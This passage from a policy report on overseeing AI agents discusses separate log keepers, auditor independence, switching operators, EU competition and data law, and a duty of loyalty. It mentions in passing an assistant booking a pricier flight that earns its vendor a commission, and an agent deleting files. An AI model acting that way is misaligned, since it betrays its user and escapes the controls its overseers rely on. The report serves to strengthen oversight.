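| The log keeper loses entries | Probably stays hidden | Other teams' records may reveal the gap | Other companies' records may reveal the gap |
| The gateway and the log share a software fault | Probably stays hidden | Probably stays hidden | Probably stays hidden |
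| Everyone with a role agrees to hide a violation | Stays hidden | Stays hidden | Stays hidden unless an outsider, such as the email's recipient, has a record |

Separate teams are therefore a reasonable defence against a careless or dishonest employee. A client who suspects the whole firm needs separate companies, and those help only if they are independent in practice. For example, a log keeper that earns half its revenue from one deployer has reason to avoid asking that deployer awkward questions.

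### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor needs the claim and the decision rule fixed in advance, as Zhao requires, because the operator could otherwise adjust the claim to fit the evidence. Karim's employer, for example, might say a recruiter "reviewed" every rejection. If the log showed that recruiters spent two seconds on each one, the employer could say two seconds counted as a review. A better claim would be that a recruiter opened both the application and the agent's reasons before every rejection sent in May.

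The auditor then needs records directly from the parties that wrote them. Financial auditors look for missing entries by tracing an outside record, such as a bank's confirmation, into the company's books. An agent's auditor would similarly start with the gateway's deliveries rather than the agent's log.

The collapse of the German payment company Wirecard in 2020 shows why the source of audit evidence matters. The company failed after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out probably not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had reportedly relied for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from a bank in Singapore. An agent's auditor could make the same mistake by accepting a copy of the gateway's log from the team that runs the agent.

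A deployer can't promise to give an auditor records that its vendors may refuse to release. Its contract with each vendor that writes these records has to include the right to obtain them. That right should outlast the contract, since a dispute may begin after the deployer has changed vendors.

Auditors also need protection from the companies they examine. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, so a strict audit could have cost it both. After Enron's collapse, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client and made it illegal for executives to coerce or mislead auditors. An AI agent's auditor could have similar protection if someone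 other than the agent's operator appointed the auditor and set its fee in advance.

If the audit report lists every missing or lost record, as Zhao advises, an operator gains less by losing evidence. But Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment. Testing it would mean planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict.

METR may review Anthropic's test transcripts. This would resemble a real audit in some ways, but Anthropic would supply the transcripts, so METR couldn't confirm from them alone that none were missing.

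### Questions for buyers

A buyer can ask for much of this before signing a contract, when the vendor most wants to please. Zhao recommends asking vendors to state their claims precisely, name the writer of every record, and say whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain those records. Common sales claims lead to different requests:

| Vendor's claim | What the buyer should ask for |
|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one the vendor documented | Records from actual runs that identify the model, the tool descriptions and the controls in force |
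| The log covers every external action | A second record from a writer the agent doesn't control |
| A person approves every external message | Grants from the authorization server that cover the recipient and the contents |
| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | A checkpoint held by another party, and a separate test for missing entries |
| Tests show that the agent catches excessive permissions | The version tested, and results for each data source beside a very simple method |

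The last request matters because an average can hide poor results on individual sources. Zhao's own benchmark contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources and scores methods for finding excessive permissions from 0 to 1. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, only a little above the 0.601 for flagging every configuration. The rules' scores on individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and they did slightly worse than flagging everything on two of the six, so a buyer whose agents resembled those two sources would gain nothing from the rules.

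A large bank can make these requests a condition of purchase, but a small shop will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Small buyers could ask a trade association to negotiate on their behalf or commission one audit for all of them.

### Moving grants, policies and logs

An operator has more reason to satisfy its customers if they can leave. For a firm that has outsourced both its authorization server and its gateway, leaving would involve several steps:

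1. **List the existing access.** The firm needs every grant, with the agent, the person who approved it, the service, the permitted operations and the expiry date.
2. **Translate the policies.** The old operator can export its rules as text, but the new gateway may interpret them differently. The firm can run past requests through both systems and investigate every decision that differs.
3. **Replace the grants.** A service that trusts tokens from the old authorization server won't automatically trust the new one. OAuth also ties refresh tokens to the software that received them, so the new operator generally can't just copy them. Users or administrators have to approve the access again.
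4. **Run both systems briefly.** This avoids an interruption, but for a while each agent has two sets of working access.
5. **Cancel the old grants.** The firm should check with each outside service that its old access no longer works, in case the former operator failed to cancel it or someone stole a token.
6. **Export the logs.** The copy should include the signatures, the public keys that verify them, any checkpoints, and a table that matches old agent identifiers to new ones.

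The third step could take the most work. If 500 employees have each connected six accounts, they have to approve 3,000 grants. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours, and many employees will probably stop reading the requests after the second one. Administrators can approve some access for everyone at once, which is faster but gives each employee less say.

A firm can make it easier to switch operators later by controlling its own authorization server and web domain, even if it rents the gateway. Services would then keep trusting the same issuer when the gateway changed. Permissions signed with a user's own key could also remain valid after the switch, provided the agents kept their keys and the services still recognised the format.

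Moving a log can weaken it as evidence. The deployer can't quietly edit the log while the old operator holds it, but after the move the deployer may hold the only copy, and an outsider would have to trust the deployer not to have altered it. The deployer can avoid this by leaving a checkpoint with a third party before the transfer, or by paying the old operator to keep its copy until the period for any likely dispute has passed.

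### What competition and data law already require

The EU Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. The rules have applied since 12 September 2025, according to Goodwin Procter's *Navigating The EU Data Act* (2025). As adopted, the Act limits the notice period to two months and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the transfer. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) describes the Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025.

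A rented gateway or authorization server would probably count as a cloud service under the Act. The customer could then take the data generated by its use of the service, which should include much of the audit trail, although the provider may withhold trade secrets. The customer should also be able to take the policies it wrote. But a right to export data doesn't oblige an outside service to accept a new operator's tokens, so the customer would still have to replace its grants.

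The Data Act also requires the old provider to erase the customer's data once the retrieval period ends. That protects privacy but can destroy the only copy of the log that the customer couldn't have edited. The two companies may agree on a later erasure date, and a firm that expects a dispute should do so.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses need in order to reach users. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must give rival AI assistants the same access to 11 Android features as its own assistant, Gemini. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that, if the user consents, rivals will be able to read what is on the screen, act inside other apps, and complete tasks in the background, such as ordering food. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of these changes. The decision is binding,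 though Google can challenge it in court, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

Google strongly opposed the decision, warning that such deep access bypasses safeguards and could cause a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google has a commercial reason to say so, but the danger is real, because a malicious assistant that can operate other apps could open a banking app or read private messages.

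The Commission responded by letting Google restrict five of the features, including acting inside other apps, to assistants that obtain a certificate. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement because Google can certify its competitors. Independent bodies may also issue certificates, but Google approves those bodies, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google may also suspend an assistant temporarily if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. Separation of duties would suggest that someone other than Google should appoint the appeals body.

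The final decision also made less of Google's compliance reporting automatically public than the April draft would have. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, had called that draft "substantive and well-targeted". With less of the reporting automatically public, rivals will find it harder to show that Google treats them worse than it treats Gemini.

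Regulators can use ordinary competition law to act before an investigation ends. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants free of charge, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Meta had banned them and later introduced fees. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the interim order can last up to three years during the investigation. The Commission hasn't yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

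The DMA will also apply to more of the systems on which companies run agents. In December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026). *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the DMA's duty to work with competitors' products could extend to cloud services. Such a duty could help a firm use one company's agents with another company's gateway, but it wouldn't by itself transfer the firm's grants.

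OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide market for agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence. Its summary of the opinion, *AI agents*, warns that agents' stored histories make switching harder and recommends that users be able to change agents without losing much information or functionality. It also warns against letting one operator govern the technical standards. Companies don't have to follow these recommendations.

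### Duties of loyalty and the problem of proof

Switching helps Dana only if she knows that her assistant has served her badly. Suppose it books a €380 flight that earns the assistant's vendor a commission, even though it found a suitable one for €310. The purchase is within her €400 limit, so no permission or gateway would stop it. A duty of loyalty would forbid it, because the vendor would have to put her interests ahead of its own.

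Human agents already owe a duty of loyalty to the people they represent. Since an AI agent isn't a legal person, the duty would have to fall on a company, most naturally the one that controls how the agent makes its choices. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies with sensitive data about their users should be "information fiduciaries", with duties somewhat like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty in privacy law. The US senator Brian Schatz included one in the Data Care Act, a bill he introduced in 2018 that did not become law. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish an agent that represents its user from a go-between that serves both sides, and this distinction would help a court decide which agents owe the duty.

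Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from conduct that a duty to users forbids. Balkin replies that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. A vendor that earns most of its money from commissions would still face constant pressure to interpret its duty narrowly.

Proving a breach is harder than defining one. Dana would need to know which flights the assistant found, how it ranked them and what the airlines paid, and the vendor has all of that information. The law of trusts offers a partial solution. A trustee, who manages property for somebody else, must keep accounts and show them to the beneficiary, and courts often resolve doubts against a trustee whose records are missing. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. If the trust rule applied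 to agents, the operator would bear it if it had a duty to keep that record.

The European Commission proposed something similar in its AI Liability Directive in 2022. A court would have presumed that a company had breached its duty of care if the company disobeyed an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules contain a comparable presumption, but it wouldn't help Dana recover the extra €70 because those rules don't cover purely financial losses.

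A presumption against the operator works when someone can show that the log is incomplete. If Dana's bank statement shows a payment that the assistant's log omits, a court can hold the omission against the operator. But if the log leaves out the €310 flight and nobody else recorded the search, Dana can't show the court that anything is missing. A legal duty therefore works best when an outside party also keeps a record. It should also allow for honest failures, perhaps by letting an operator rebut the presumption with someone else's records.

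### The costs of dividing control

Dividing control can delay the response to an emergency. If an agent starts deleting files and three companies must agree to stop it, the files may be gone before all three respond. To avoid this, the firm can require two approvals to grant access but let any one party revoke it, though this makes mistaken shutdowns more common. If each of three companies wrongly stops the agents twice a year, the firm has six interruptions instead of two.

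Sensitive data can leak from each additional log keeper, so Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to judge the claim, with limits on who may read it and for how long. An outside company could also store encrypted entries while someone else holds the key, but an investigation would then take longer to start.

The expense falls hardest on small firms. A shop with five employees can't assign a separate team to each role. Its owner could instead check the agent's purchases against the bank statement every month, as many small businesses already do with their bookkeeping. This won't catch every improper action, but the bank's record costs the owner nothing extra.

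Several companies can also blame one another when something goes wrong. If the assistant buys a €900 ticket, the company that issued the grant may say the gateway should have blocked the purchase, while the gateway's operator may say it applied the policy it received. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists logs, identities and the links between them as the way to work out who caused an outcome, but assembling them could take months. Dana shouldn't have to wait that long, so a contract or a law could require one company to refund her first and let it recover the money from whichever company was at fault.
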